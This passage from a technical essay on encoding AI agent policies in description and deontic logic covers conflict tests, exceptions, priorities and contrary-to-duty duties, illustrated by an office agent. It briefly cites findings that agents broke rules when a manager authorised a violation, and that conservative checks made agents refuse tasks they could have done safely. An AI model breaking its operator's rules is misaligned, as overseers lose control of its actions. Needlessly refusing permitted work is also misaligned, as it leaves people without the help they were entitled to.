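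Company policies for agents contain fewer such clauses, but they still have some. Bhat and colleagues give "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the terms "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't capture.

One remedy for a vague term is to replace it with something a program can check. "Sensitive data" might become "any file on the following list". The rule is then definite, but it no longer covers sensitive files missing from the list, and the translator should record the difference. The substitute can also be too broad. Bhat and colleagues derived checks from a list of failures for agents to avoid, including "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". The list didn't define "necessary", so the checks were conservative. The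 agents' safety score rose from 49% to 58%, but they became less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely.

The translator can also leave "harmful" as an undefined class and let a person or a language model decide what belongs in it. Doyle and Patil called this a "fake" primitive. The reasoner will never classify anything as harmful by itself, but it can still detect conflicts between rules that use the word, such as one that forbids every harmful message and another that requires the agent to forward every harmful message to the security team.

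Undefined names also cause false alarms. A reasoner treats any two classes as able to overlap unless an axiom rules it out. Given "the agent may do what the user asks" and "the agent must not do anything harmful", it will report that a user could ask for something harmful. Everyone who writes an AI policy already knows that, and Mowshowitz remarks that the Model Spec's five values are frequently in conflict because the document is about trade-offs. In a policy full of undefined terms, reports like this could outnumber the useful ones. If the translator marks the undefined names, the company can set aside the conflicts that depend on them and look first at those that follow from definite conditions.

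## Encoding permissions and prohibitions and testing them for conflict

After writing each rule's condition as a class, a translator still has to express the rule's verdict. The simplest way is to add two classes of actions, Permitted and Prohibited, and make each condition class a subclass of one of them.

### Verdicts as classes of actions

For the first two rules of the office policy, the axioms are:

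- **R1.** Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer ⊑ Permitted
- **R2.** Transmission ⊓ ∃sentTo.Outsider ⊓ ∃contains.PersonalData ⊑ Prohibited
- **Exclusion.** Permitted ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ ⊥

In words, every email to a customer is permitted, every transmission of personal data to an outsider is prohibited, and no action is both. All three axioms can be expressed in EL.

Krister Segerberg's deontic action logic (DAL), a logic of permitted and forbidden actions, uses the same idea. *Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) describes a DAL model as a set of possible ways of carrying out actions, with two non-overlapping subsets, one permitted and one forbidden. An action is permitted if every way of carrying it out is in the permitted subset, and forbidden if every way is in the forbidden one. Some ways may be in neither, so "not permitted" doesn't mean "forbidden". The same is true of the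 OWL version, where the axioms don't determine whether the agent may read a calendar if no rule mentions calendars.

This means that in DAL, permission to do "α or β" amounts to permission for each of them. As encoded, R1 therefore permits every email to a customer, whatever it contains. The policy writer may have meant only that writing to customers is one of the agent's tasks, subject to all the other rules. The translator should ask which was meant, because R1 conflicts with R2 only on the first reading.

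### Why a consistency check finds nothing

Suppose the axioms about the company's business, the *domain axioms*, include Email ⊑ Transmission and CustomerRecord ⊑ PersonalData. If the translator adds the three axioms above and runs a consistency check, the reasoner reports that the ontology is consistent. But consider an email m that carries personal data to an outside customer:

1. m is an email to a customer, so it is permitted.
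2. m is also a transmission, because every email is one. It carries personal data to an outsider, so it is prohibited.
3. Nothing is both permitted and prohibited, so m cannot exist.

The reasoner has concluded that nobody can send such an email, although the agent could send one at any moment. Rules about what the agent may do have become a claim about what can happen. DAL has the same consequence as one of its axioms:

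(P(α) ∧ F(α)) ↔ (α = 0),

where P means "permitted", F means "forbidden" and 0 is the impossible action. In the words of *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019), "only an impossible action is both permitted and forbidden".

Checking that every class can have a member, as Lam and colleagues did, doesn't reveal the conflict either. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (Lambrix, 2019) calls a TBox *incoherent* if it contains an unsatisfiable class, meaning one that can't have a member. Reasoners look for such classes among those named in the ontology. Email, Customer, Permitted and the other named classes can all have members, but the ontology has no name for emails that carry personal data to outside customers.

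As with the bulletin that was both internal and external, the conflict appears only when somebody records an actual case in the ABox, which for the office agent would be after it had sent the email. Every statement follows from an inconsistent ontology, so the reasoner then couldn't answer any other question usefully.

### A test that finds the conflict

Let D be the domain axioms and N the norms, meaning the axioms for the rules together with the exclusion. For a permission with condition A and a prohibition with condition B, the translator forms the class A ⊓ B of actions that meet both conditions. The two rules conflict if

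D ⊭ A ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥ and D ∪ N ⊨ A ⊓ B ⊑ ⊥.

Such an action is possible under the domain axioms alone but becomes impossible once the norms are added. Apart from the condition on authority, this matches the definition by Xie and colleagues, which requires that both rules apply in some feasible situation and that their requirements are incompatible.

For R1 and R2 the class is

Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer ⊓ Transmission ⊓ ∃sentTo.Outsider ⊓ ∃contains.PersonalData.

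With the domain axioms alone, the reasoner can build a consistent example in which an email m contains personal data d and has a customer c and an outsider o as recipients, so the class is satisfiable. Adding the norms makes m both permitted and prohibited, so the class becomes unsatisfiable, which shows that R1 and R2 conflict.

In the example, c and o can also be different people, which the author may not have considered. The class therefore includes an email to an employee who is also a customer, copied to a supplier. R1 permits the email because one recipient is a customer, and R2 prohibits it because the other is an outsider.

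For rules as simple as these, the half of the test that adds the norms always succeeds, because A ⊓ B lies inside both Permitted and Prohibited. The result therefore depends on whether the domain axioms allow the overlap. Adding the norms is informative when a rule has exceptions, because its axiom then covers less than its condition. It is also informative when the author tests a kind of action the company carries out every day, such as sending invoices, instead of A ⊓ B.

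It would be cheaper to test each rule's condition alone, with 100 tests for 100 rules, but this misses most conflicts. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, studied rules for robots and other automated systems, which their N-Check method translates into a form of first-order logic. They distinguish two situations:

- In a *vacuous conflict*, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. For example, one rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, and another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request.
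- In a *situational conflict*, the clash depends on circumstances. One rule forbids opening the curtains for 30 minutes after a request, and another requires it within 40 minutes of a call for support. They clash if the call came ten minutes before the request.

Testing rules one at a time can find only vacuous conflicts. Feng and colleagues found no vacuous conflicts in 233 rules for nine systems, but found 20 situational ones. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, which probably removed the most obvious clashes. R1 and R2 also conflict only in some situations, since an email to a customer about opening hours breaks neither.

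### Using the same ontology to check single actions

The exclusion axiom is useful for the conflict test but harmful in an ontology that also has to record what the agent does. The translator can replace it with

Permitted ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ Conflicted.

An email that falls under both rules then becomes a member of Conflicted. The ontology stays consistent, so the reasoner can still answer queries about other messages. Two rules conflict if A ⊓ B can have members and all of them are in Conflicted.

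Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, argue that logics for norms should always distinguish conflicts from contradictions. They define a conflict as a situation in which two norms hold and complying with one means violating the other. Their example is a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one rule requires people to leave and another requires them to stay. Everyone in the building will break one of the rules, but that is logically possible.

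When a permission conflicts with a prohibition, an agent can comply with both by not taking the action. The office agent breaks R2 if it sends the email that R1 permits, but it breaks neither rule if it doesn't send it. An agent that treats every such action as prohibited therefore breaks neither rule, though it may fail to do useful work that the company meant to allow.

Robaldo and Pozzato represent each action as an object, so that an ontology can describe an action as permitted or prohibited without stating that it happens. Their system stores these descriptions in RDF, the W3C's data format, and derives conclusions with rules in the query language SPARQL. They also describe two frameworks that use OWL 2 for norms. Bonatti and colleagues published one in 2020 for checking policies against the European Union's data protection regulation, and Francesconi and Governatori published the other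 in 2023. Both groups chose OWL 2 to limit the computation required, and both use subsumption to check compliance, keeping the rules fixed while the actions vary, and so find which individuals comply with the norms.

### How many tests a policy needs

A policy with 40 permissions and 60 prohibitions needs 40 × 60 = 2,400 tests, one for each pairing of a permission with a prohibition. Two permissions can't conflict, and neither can two prohibitions, because an agent can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. Larger groups need no separate tests, because any action that is both permitted and prohibited falls under at least one permission and one prohibition, and those two rules already conflict.

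In EL, each test takes polynomial time. The translator can also run all the tests at once by giving each pair a class name, such as Pair₇,₁₂, and making it a subclass of the conditions of both permission 7 and prohibition 12. This adds 2,400 names and 4,800 short axioms. A single classification with the domain axioms identifies every pair that can't have members, and the remaining pairs are the conflicts.

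That guarantee does not hold if the conditions need "or", "not" or "only". A company that allows eight hours for an overnight check has 12 seconds for each pair. If a few tests run out of time, the results for the other pairs are still valid, and someone can examine the unfinished ones by hand.

### Why obligations need different tests

A permission and a prohibition conflict as soon as some action falls under both. An obligation usually leaves the agent a choice of how to fulfil it, so an overlap does no harm. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation of every order. R2 prohibits confirmations that carry personal data to outsiders, but the agent can send one without any. The obligation conflicts with the prohibitions only if every possible confirmation is prohibited. With the exclusion axiom left out of N, the test is

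D ⊭ Confirmation ⊑ ⊥ and D ∪ N ⊨ Confirmation ⊑ Prohibited.

Several prohibitions can block an obligation together when none of them does so alone. Suppose one rule prohibits confirmations by email, another prohibits them by post, and the company has no other way to send them:

Confirmation ⊑ ByEmail ⊔ ByPost

The agent could fulfil the obligation under either prohibition alone by using the other route, but it can't under both. The test finds this conflict because N contains all the prohibitions at once. However, the axiom has an "or" on the right, so the ontology is no longer in EL. Feng and colleagues use the same idea for deadlines. Their method reports a conflict when the periods in which an action is forbidden completely cover the period in which it has to happen.

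This test also suits the weaker reading of R1, on which emailing customers is only one of the agent's tasks. On that reading, an overlap with R2 is harmless, but the policy is faulty if it prohibits every email to a customer. That could happen if every such email contained the customer's own address and R2 covered the recipient's own data. Feng and colleagues run a similar check on whether the rules allow the behaviour that a system exists to provide. One of the nine case studies was a system that keeps drivers attentive in partly automated cars, and its rules prevented it from achieving two of its main purposes.

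Obligations can also conflict with each other, and testing them in pairs isn't enough. Suppose every reply to a complaint must satisfy three rules:

- It must fit in a single text message.
- It must quote the complaint in full.
- It must include the company's legal notice.

A policy may require every reply to fit in one message, quote the complaint and include a notice. If a reply can meet any two of these requirements but not all three, the agent can't write an acceptable reply. The axiom OneMessage ⊓ QuotesComplaint ⊓ HasNotice ⊑ ⊥ expresses this conflict.

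For n obligations with conditions T₁, …, Tₙ and requirements Q₁, …, Qₙ, the test is whether the conditions can hold together without the requirements but not with them:

Under D, an individual can belong to all of T₁, …, Tₙ at once (D ⊭ T₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Tₙ ⊑ ⊥), but none can belong to all of T₁, …, Tₙ and Q₁, …, Qₙ at once (D ⊨ T₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Tₙ ⊓ Q₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Qₙ ⊑ ⊥).

With 40 obligations there are 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and over a trillion possible groups in all. Obligations with the same condition need only one test, on the whole group, because an agent that can meet all of them at once can meet any selection of them. For obligations with different conditions, the company has to stop at some group size. Triples are a reasonable limit, since each of the 20 situational conflicts that Feng and colleagues found involved two or three rules. However, their method doesn't detect every situational conflict, so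 larger ones may exist.

The translator also has to decide whether the obligations concern the same action. Robaldo and Pozzato discuss a duty to pay in cash and a duty to pay by card. These conflict if they apply to the same payment, but someone who has to pay rent in cash and taxes by card can do both. The formula above assumes that one action has to meet every requirement, so it would flag a duty to inform a supervisor by email and a duty to inform the supervisor by phone as a conflict, although the agent can do both.

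### False alarms and hidden conflicts

The results depend on how complete the domain axioms are. For example, if a policy permits the agent to issue refunds but prohibits it from charging customers' cards, the test gives a false alarm until the translator adds Refund ⊓ Charge ⊑ ⊥.

Some reports that look like false alarms are correct. For example, a policy may say that the agent may email employees and must not email outsiders. The test reports a conflict even when the ontology states that no employee is an outsider, because a single email can go to both an employee and an outsider, and the policy doesn't determine whether the agent may send it.

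People who build ontologies often leave out disjointness axioms. In *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models*, Crum, De Santis and colleagues (2024) cite a count from 2006 in which only 97 of 1,275 ontologies contained any. The researchers suggest that people find such facts so obvious that they don't realise a program lacks them.

Crum and colleagues used language models to add missing disjointness axioms to DBpedia, a general ontology based on Wikipedia that had only 23. Asking "Can an A be a B?" worked better than asking whether two classes were disjoint. With no other explanation of the task, Llama 3 judged 80% of the test pairs correctly when asked the first question and 37% when asked the second. On the full ontology, the best method missed some disjoint pairs and wrongly labelled others as disjoint. For example, it judged that an identifier could be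 a district and that a mosque could not be a museum, although Hagia Sophia has been both. The models had fewer than ten billion parameters and date from 2024, so current models should do better.

For a safety policy, the mosque mistake is more dangerous, because a false exclusion can hide a real conflict. A company could run the conflict test first, ask a model only about the pairs of classes behind each reported conflict, and have a person confirm every exclusion that would dismiss one. If the vocabulary is small, a person could check the pairs without a model, since 60 class names form only 1,770 pairs.

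Missing links between classes can hide conflicts. Suppose the author tests the class of invoices, defined as emails to outside customers that contain a customer record. If the ontology lacks the axiom CustomerRecord ⊑ PersonalData, the reasoner derives that invoices are permitted but not that they are prohibited, so it reports no conflict. The test on R1 and R2 still reports a conflict because the class it tests explicitly mentions personal data.

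Links of this kind are easy to omit. Lambrix reports that two ontologies used in a regular evaluation of matching software lacked at least 121 and 83 correct subclass statements. In another case, a literature search would have lost 55% of its results if the medical vocabulary it used had not stated that scleritis is a disease of the sclera, the white of the eye.

Which error a missing axiom causes depends on the test:

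| Missing from the ontology | Does a permission overlap with a prohibition? | Can the agent fulfil its obligations? |
|---|---|---|
| two classes exclude each other | possible false alarm | possible hidden conflict |
| one class contains another | possible false alarm | possible hidden conflict |

The more axioms are missing from the ontology, the more situations it allows. The overlap test then reports too many conflicts, because it reports one whenever it finds a possible situation. The tests for obligations report too few, because they report a conflict when the axioms leave the agent no acceptable action. For example, if nothing in the ontology excludes a payment that is both in cash and by card, these tests will miss the conflict between Robaldo and Pozzato's two duties, since one such payment would satisfy both. Tests of everyday actions such as invoices also tend to miss conflicts,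 because they depend on deriving both verdicts. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence that a policy is free of conflicts than passing the overlap test for every pair.

### Finding the rules behind a conflict

When a class turns out to be unsatisfiable, the author needs to know which axioms are responsible. A *justification* for a result is a set of axioms from the ontology that implies the result and has no smaller subset that does. With the exclusion axiom in place, the class of invoices is unsatisfiable, and the justification has eight members:

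| Axiom | Origin |
|---|---|
| Invoice ⊑ Email | domain |
| Invoice ⊑ ∃sentTo.(Customer ⊓ Outsider) | domain |
| Invoice ⊑ ∃contains.CustomerRecord | domain |
| CustomerRecord ⊑ PersonalData | domain |
| Email ⊑ Transmission | domain |
| Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer ⊑ Permitted | R1 |
| Transmission ⊓ ∃sentTo.Outsider ⊓ ∃contains.PersonalData ⊑ Prohibited | R2 |
| Permitted ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ ⊥ | exclusion |

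The policy may have 200 rules, but only R1 and R2 appear in the table, so the author can ignore the rest.

A program can find a justification with any reasoner. One method that Lambrix describes adds axioms to an empty set until the class becomes unsatisfiable, then removes each axiom that isn't needed. In *Direct computation of diagnoses for ontology debugging* (2012), Shchekotykhin, Fleiss and colleagues compare a simple version of this method with a faster one that repeatedly splits the ontology into parts. For an ontology of m axioms and a justification of k axioms, the simple version needs up to about m calls to the reasoner, and the faster one about k log(m/k). With 800 axioms and a justification of eight, this is 800 calls against roughly 53, ignoring constant factors.

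Deleting any one of the eight axioms would make invoices possible again. Deleting CustomerRecord ⊑ PersonalData is logically as good as any other choice, but the ontology would lose a true statement, and the reasoner could no longer infer that R2 applies to customer records. Lambrix warns that purely logical repair systems may prefer such solutions and recommends involving a domain expert. The approach of Shchekotykhin and colleagues lets the user mark some axioms as background knowledge that the program must treat as correct. If the translator marks the domain axioms and the exclusion this way, only R1 and R2 remain as candidates for change.

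One clash can make many classes unsatisfiable. The earlier clash over invoices, for example, also made month-end mailings unsatisfiable. Lambrix mentions an ontology, TAMBIS, with 144 unsatisfiable classes. By sorting these classes by the rules in each justification, the policy's author can see which ones have a common cause.

A result can also have several justifications, and a repair has to break all of them, so the number of possible repairs grows quickly. Shchekotykhin and colleagues report a transport ontology in which nine minimal sets of clashing axioms led to 1,782 minimal repairs. They describe a program that lets the user narrow these down by answering questions about whether particular statements should follow from the corrected ontology. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining repairs, 11 questions would be enough.

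These methods find axioms to delete, but people who repair policies rarely delete rules. In the study by Feng and colleagues, an ethicist, a lawyer, engineers and other specialists used similar diagnoses to correct their own rules. They added a rule in 60% of the changes, refined one in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. Most of the problems were gaps in the rules, so adding rules was the natural fix. R1 and R2 are both sensible, so their author would probably keep both and state which takes priority.

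## Exceptions, priorities and duties that follow a violation

OWL cannot state that one axiom takes priority over another or is an exception to it, and the office policy needs both. R2 forbids the agent from sending personal data outside the company, and R3 allows it if the person concerned has consented. People read R3 as an exception to R2, but a reasoner treats both rules as holding in every case.

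### Why an exception shows up as a conflict

OWL is *monotonic*, which means adding an axiom never withdraws a conclusion. If O ⊨ α, then O ∪ {β} ⊨ α for every axiom β. A new axiom can only rule out possible situations, so whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain.

Let Export be the class of transmissions that carry personal data to an outsider. Let Consented be the class of transmissions to which everyone whose data they contain has agreed. The two rules are then:

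- **R2.** Export ⊑ Prohibited
- **R3.** Export ⊓ Consented ⊑ Permitted

R2 alone implies that exports with consent are prohibited. R3 can't cancel this conclusion and only adds that the same exports are permitted. Since nothing can be both prohibited and permitted, the reasoner infers that exports with consent can't exist.

*Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (Britz, Casini and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one more level of exception, in which students pay no tax, employed students do, and employed students who are parents don't. In ordinary ALC, these statements imply that there are no employed students.

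Rules that override other rules are common. Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro (2020) point out in *Defeasible reasoning in Description Logics* that legislators often add norms that partly override earlier ones. Access-control languages have similar mechanisms, such as the principle that a denial overrides a permission.

### Writing the exception into the rule

The translator can change R2 to "sending out personal data without consent is prohibited":

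Export ⊓ ¬Consented ⊑ Prohibited

This removes the conflict, but the axiom is equivalent to

Export ⊑ Prohibited ⊔ Consented.

The right side of the axiom now contains an "or", so the policy is no longer in EL and the reasoner has to go through cases again. A policy author who wants to stay in EL can introduce a class Unconsented, disjoint from Consented, but the reasoner then can't draw any conclusion that depends on every export being either Consented or Unconsented.

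Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Suppose the legal department adds that the agent must not send out health data even with consent, except to the person's own doctor. The rewritten rules are:

- Export ⊓ ¬Consented ⊑ Prohibited
- Export ⊓ Consented ⊓ ¬Health ⊑ Permitted
- Export ⊓ Consented ⊓ Health ⊓ ¬ToDoctor ⊑ Prohibited
- Export ⊓ Consented ⊓ Health ⊓ ToDoctor ⊑ Permitted

Each new exception adds a "not" to the rule it limits. This is manageable for a single chain of exceptions, although someone has to edit an old rule for each new exception.

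Ranked rules are worse. If the highest-ranked applicable rule wins, each rule has to exclude the conditions of all higher-ranked rules with the opposite verdict. In the policy with 2,400 pairs of a permission and a prohibition, the lower-ranked rule in each pair needs an exclusion. The exclusions can also be long. If R2 outranks R1, then R1 becomes

Email ⊓ ∃sentTo.Customer ⊓ (¬Transmission ⊔ ∀sentTo.¬Outsider ⊔ ∀contains.¬PersonalData) ⊑ Permitted.

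A translator can avoid all this by keeping the priorities outside the ontology. Each rule's condition gets a class name, and a separate list records which rules take priority over which. The reasoner, still working in EL, determines which conditions an email meets, and a small program then selects the rule with priority. In the conflict test, the company ignores any overlap that the list settles, much as Xie and colleagues ignore clashes between rules of unequal authority. The drawback is that the reasoner does not have the final verdict, so if an axiom requires an alert for every prohibited transmission, the small program has to apply that axiom too.

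### Rules that hold "usually"

*Defeasible* description logics add statements of the form "a C is usually a D", written here as C ⇝ D, which other statements can override. Britz and colleagues study a method called *rational closure*, which works out the priorities itself by giving precedence to rules with more specific conditions. Applied to three of the rules, it starts from:

- **R2.** Export ⇝ Prohibited
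- **R3.** Export ⊓ Consented ⇝ Permitted
- **Health rule.** Export ⊓ Consented ⊓ Health ⇝ Prohibited

The program ranks them in rounds:

1. It treats all three as exceptionless and tests whether each rule's condition can be met. Exports in general are possible, but consented exports are not. R2 gets rank 0, and the other two go to the next round.
2. With only R3 and the health rule in force, consented exports are possible as long as they contain no health data. R3 gets rank 1.
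3. The health rule remains and gets rank 2.

To answer a question about a class, the program discards ranks of rules, lowest first, until the class can have members, then treats the remaining rules as having no exceptions. For consented exports, it discards R2 and concludes that they are permitted. For consented exports of health data, it also discards R3 and concludes that they are prohibited.

Every step is an ordinary test, so an existing reasoner can carry it out. Britz and colleagues prove that the problem is ExpTime-complete, as is reasoning in ALC with general axioms. For 200 rules with exceptions nested three deep, the ranking takes at most about 800 tests. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an extension of EL.

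Rational closure can drop safety rules that an exception was not meant to affect. Britz and colleagues illustrate this weakness with birds, which usually fly and usually have wings. Penguins are birds that usually don't fly, and because they are exceptional in this one respect, the method no longer concludes that they have wings. Suppose the office policy adds that exports usually need encryption. This rule has the same condition as R2 and therefore the same rank, so the program discards both for exports the customer has consented to. The customer's consent would then lift the encryption requirement along with the ban. A policy author who notices the problem can prevent it by making the encryption rule exceptionless.

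The version Britz and colleagues present also assumes an empty ABox, so it can support conclusions about kinds of email but not about an individual email such as message 17.

### Overriding only what clashes

Bonatti and colleagues developed a family of logics, DLᴺ, that discards less. For each class C, they add a class NC of its normal members. The program goes through the "usually" statements from highest to lowest priority and applies each one to NC unless doing so would make NC unsatisfiable. For normal consented exports, it accepts R3, drops R2 because R2 clashes with R3, and keeps the encryption rule, which clashes with nothing. The result is an ordinary ontology that any suitable reasoner can process.

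The author can also choose the priorities. By default, the more specific condition takes priority, but Bonatti and colleagues note that a later rule could override an earlier one instead. The Model Spec's levels of authority could also serve as priorities.

DLᴺ differs from most of its competitors when no priority settles a conflict. *Optimizing the computation of overriding* (Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro, 2015) gives the example of project coordinators, who are both administrative and research staff. Administrative staff may usually sign payments and research staff usually may not, and neither rule is more specific than the other. Most defeasible logics then don't conclude either that coordinators may sign or that they may not. If the company's system allows whatever no rule forbids, coordinators can sign payments even if the company never meant them to, while a system that forbids whatever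 no rule allows may block legitimate work.

In DLᴺ, both statements apply to normal project coordinators, so that class becomes unsatisfiable and an ordinary check finds it. R1 and R2 would conflict in the same way. Neither condition contains the other, so the class of normal emails that carry personal data to outside customers would be unsatisfiable. The check would not report R2 and R3, because R3 is more specific. The author would therefore see the conflicts that need a decision and not the intended exceptions.

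The extra computation is modest, and reasoning in DLᴺ stays in polynomial time when the underlying logic is EL++. Other defeasible description logics can take far longer, and *Defeasible Inclusions in Low-Complexity DLs* (2014) cites cases that reach triple exponential time. Bonatti and colleagues tested DLᴺ on the Gene Ontology, which has 20,465 class names. When they turned a quarter of its axioms into "usually" statements, a query took 55 seconds with the simple method and 0.36 seconds with an optimised one.

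In 2015 there were no real ontologies in any defeasible description logic, because the standard tools didn't support such reasoning, so these test cases had to be artificial. A company that wanted to use DLᴺ would probably have to write or adapt the program that builds the ordinary ontology, and then test that program as well.

### Defeasible deontic logic

*Deontic* logics are logics of obligation and permission. According to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), Defeasible Deontic Logic is the exception among them in handling overriding rules and having efficient provers. It builds on defeasible logic, which *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes as a set of facts, a set of rules and a relation that ranks some rules above others. In this style the two rules are:

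- **r2.** export ⇒ prohibited
- **r3.** export, consented ⇒ not prohibited
- **Ranking.** r3 > r2

If a message is an export with consent, both rules apply, and r3 overrides r2 because it ranks higher. Without consent, only r2 applies. The author never has to rewrite r2, and a later exception to r3 needs only a new rule and a new entry in the ranking. The logic also has *defeaters*, rules that can block a conclusion without establishing its opposite.

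The basic version has no classes or roles and builds rules from plain statements such as "this message is an export". An OWL reasoner could supply those statements by classifying each message first, but the conflict check would then span two systems, and a proof about one wouldn't cover the other.

### An exception or a violation?

Suppose an author writes R5 as "the agent usually does not delete logs", and the agent deletes one. A defeasible description logic can treat this as an abnormal case, just as DLᴺ infers that a person whose heart is on the right is not a typical human. The company, however, would call it a violation. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, van der Torre (2013) says that an unmet duty should count as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides it. The motivation comes from law, where offenders should have little chance to excuse their behaviour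 as merely exceptional.

R5 has no exceptions, so the translator needs a way to write a duty that always holds but that the agent can break. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that agents' compliance collapsed when a manager authorised the violation or the board had a policy on costs.

*Standard deontic logic* offers such a duty. It defines an obligation as something that is true in every *ideal alternative*, meaning every course of events in which all the actual obligations are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as the modal logic K with an added axiom, D, which corresponds to the condition that an ideal alternative always exists. Schild, in *A Correspondence Theory for Terminological Logics*, showed that ALC is a notational variant of K with several modal operators. Donini and colleagues add that a class in ALC is satisfiable exactly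 when the corresponding modal formula is. The translator can therefore write duties in ALC without any new constructor. An individual now stands for a whole course of events, and a role named "ideal" leads from it to its ideal alternatives:

| In deontic logic | In ALC |
|---|---|
| P is obligatory | ∀ideal.P |
| P is forbidden | ∀ideal.¬P |
| P is permitted | ∃ideal.P |
| an ideal alternative always exists | ⊤ ⊑ ∃ideal.⊤ |

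The axiom in the last row rules out contradictory duties. If P were both obligatory and forbidden, an ideal alternative would have to be in both P and ¬P, so none could exist.

### How a sensible policy becomes inconsistent

R6 contains two duties. Call the duty to report a deletion R6a, and the duty not to report a deletion that did not happen R6b. Let Deleted be the class of courses of events in which the agent deletes a log, and Reported the class of those in which it reports a deletion. A natural translation is:

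- **R5.** ⊤ ⊑ ∀ideal.¬Deleted
- **R6a.** Deleted ⊑ ∀ideal.Reported
- **R6b.** ⊤ ⊑ ∀ideal.(Deleted ⊔ ¬Reported)
- **Existence.** ⊤ ⊑ ∃ideal.⊤

No ideal alternative contains a deletion. If there has been a deletion, every ideal alternative contains a report. Every ideal alternative without a deletion also has no report.

Now the agent deletes a log, and someone records Deleted(w), where w is the actual course of events. The reasoner can proceed as follows:

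1. By the existence axiom, w has an ideal alternative, v.
2. By R5, v contains no deletion.
3. By R6b, v contains a deletion or lacks a report. It contains no deletion, so it lacks a report.
4. By R6a and the recorded deletion, every ideal alternative of w contains a report, so v does.
5. v both contains and lacks a report, which is a contradiction.

The ontology is inconsistent, although most people would find nothing wrong with the rules or the record. This is a version of *Chisholm's paradox*, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In the original, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. R6a and Jones's duty not to tell his neighbours are *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which take effect only when someone has broken another duty.

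Before the deletion, the ontology is consistent. All four axioms hold in a single course of events that has no deletion and no report and is its own ideal alternative. The policy therefore passes a consistency check before deployment but becomes inconsistent at the agent's first violation. That is when the company most needs to know what the agent should do next, but everything follows from an inconsistent ontology, so a compliance checker could confirm that the agent may send the next email, that it must not send it, and that it should delete the remaining logs.

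A search for unsatisfiable classes gives a warning in advance, because the axioms imply Deleted ⊑ ⊥. But the author could easily mistake this for the intended effect of R5. R5 alone only keeps deletions out of the ideal alternatives, without making them impossible. The justification for the result reveals the problem because it contains all four axioms.

### Two other translations of R6

The translation above puts the condition of R6a outside the obligation and the condition of R6b inside it. Treating both alike avoids the contradiction but changes the policy:

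| Conditions | R6a | R6b | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| both inside | ⊤ ⊑ ∀ideal.(¬Deleted ⊔ Reported) | ⊤ ⊑ ∀ideal.(Deleted ⊔ ¬Reported) | the agent must not report it |
| both outside | Deleted ⊑ ∀ideal.Reported | ¬Deleted ⊑ ∀ideal.¬Reported | every ideal alternative contains a false report |

If both conditions are placed inside the obligation, R6a has no effect because it already follows from R5. Ideal alternatives never contain a deletion, so R6b requires that they contain no report either. An agent that has deleted a log would therefore have a duty not to report it.

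With both conditions outside, the agent has a duty to report after a deletion. But R5 still keeps deletions out of the ideal alternatives, so each alternative contains a report of a deletion that did not happen, which R6b is meant to forbid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* calls this kind of result the "pragmatic oddity". Its example is a duty both to keep a promise and to apologise for breaking it.

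The Stanford Encyclopedia reports near-universal agreement that standard deontic logic can't faithfully express a contrary-to-duty obligation. A translator who gets one of these results therefore can't fix it by choosing better axioms in the same logic.

### Repairs and what they lose

The simplest repair is to drop the existence axiom. The ontology then stays consistent after a deletion, but only because w has no ideal alternatives. This makes ∀ideal.C vacuously true of w for every C. The agent would have a duty to report the deletion, a duty not to report it, and a duty to email the customer list to a competitor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

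**Conditional obligation.** Many logicians replace the plain obligation with a conditional one, O(B/A), meaning that B is obligatory given A. One way to define it is to rank courses of events from better to worse. O(B/A) is then true if the best courses of events in A are all in B. For the office policy the ranking could be:

| Course of events | Rank |
|---|---|
| no deletion, no report | best |
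| deletion and report | second |
| deletion without a report, or report without a deletion | worst |

The best courses of action overall contain no deletion, so R5 is true. Among courses with a deletion, the best contain a report, so R6a is true. Among courses without a deletion, the best contain no report, so R6b is true. All three remain true when the agent deletes a log. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) likewise shows that Chisholm's sentences are compatible when the conditional duties are expressed this way.

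The repair makes it harder to derive actual duties from conditional ones. The company wants to know what the agent must do now, so it would like to combine "report, given a deletion" with the recorded deletion and conclude "report". It might also combine "do not delete" with "do not report, given no deletion" and conclude "do not report". If the logic allows both steps without restriction, the contradiction returns.

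José Carmo and Andrew Jones restrict these steps by asking which facts the agent can still change. Once a deletion is fixed, their logic yields an *actual* duty to report, alongside an *ideal* duty neither to delete nor to report, which the agent has violated. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that the agent can't follow both and that Carmo and Jones don't make clear which duty should guide it. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) found that some of the logic's conditions clash, and Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022. Work on such logics continues, for example in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026). A company that wants to use O(B/A) needs a prover other than an OWL reasoner, because OWL has no constructor for it.

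A translator can separate primary duties from remedial ones and stay in OWL by adding a second role, "remedy", for the best that the agent can still do. R5 and R6b keep the role "ideal", and R6a becomes Deleted ⊑ ∀remedy.Reported. After a deletion, there is no contradiction because the ideal alternatives, which lack a report, are different from the remedial ones, which contain one.

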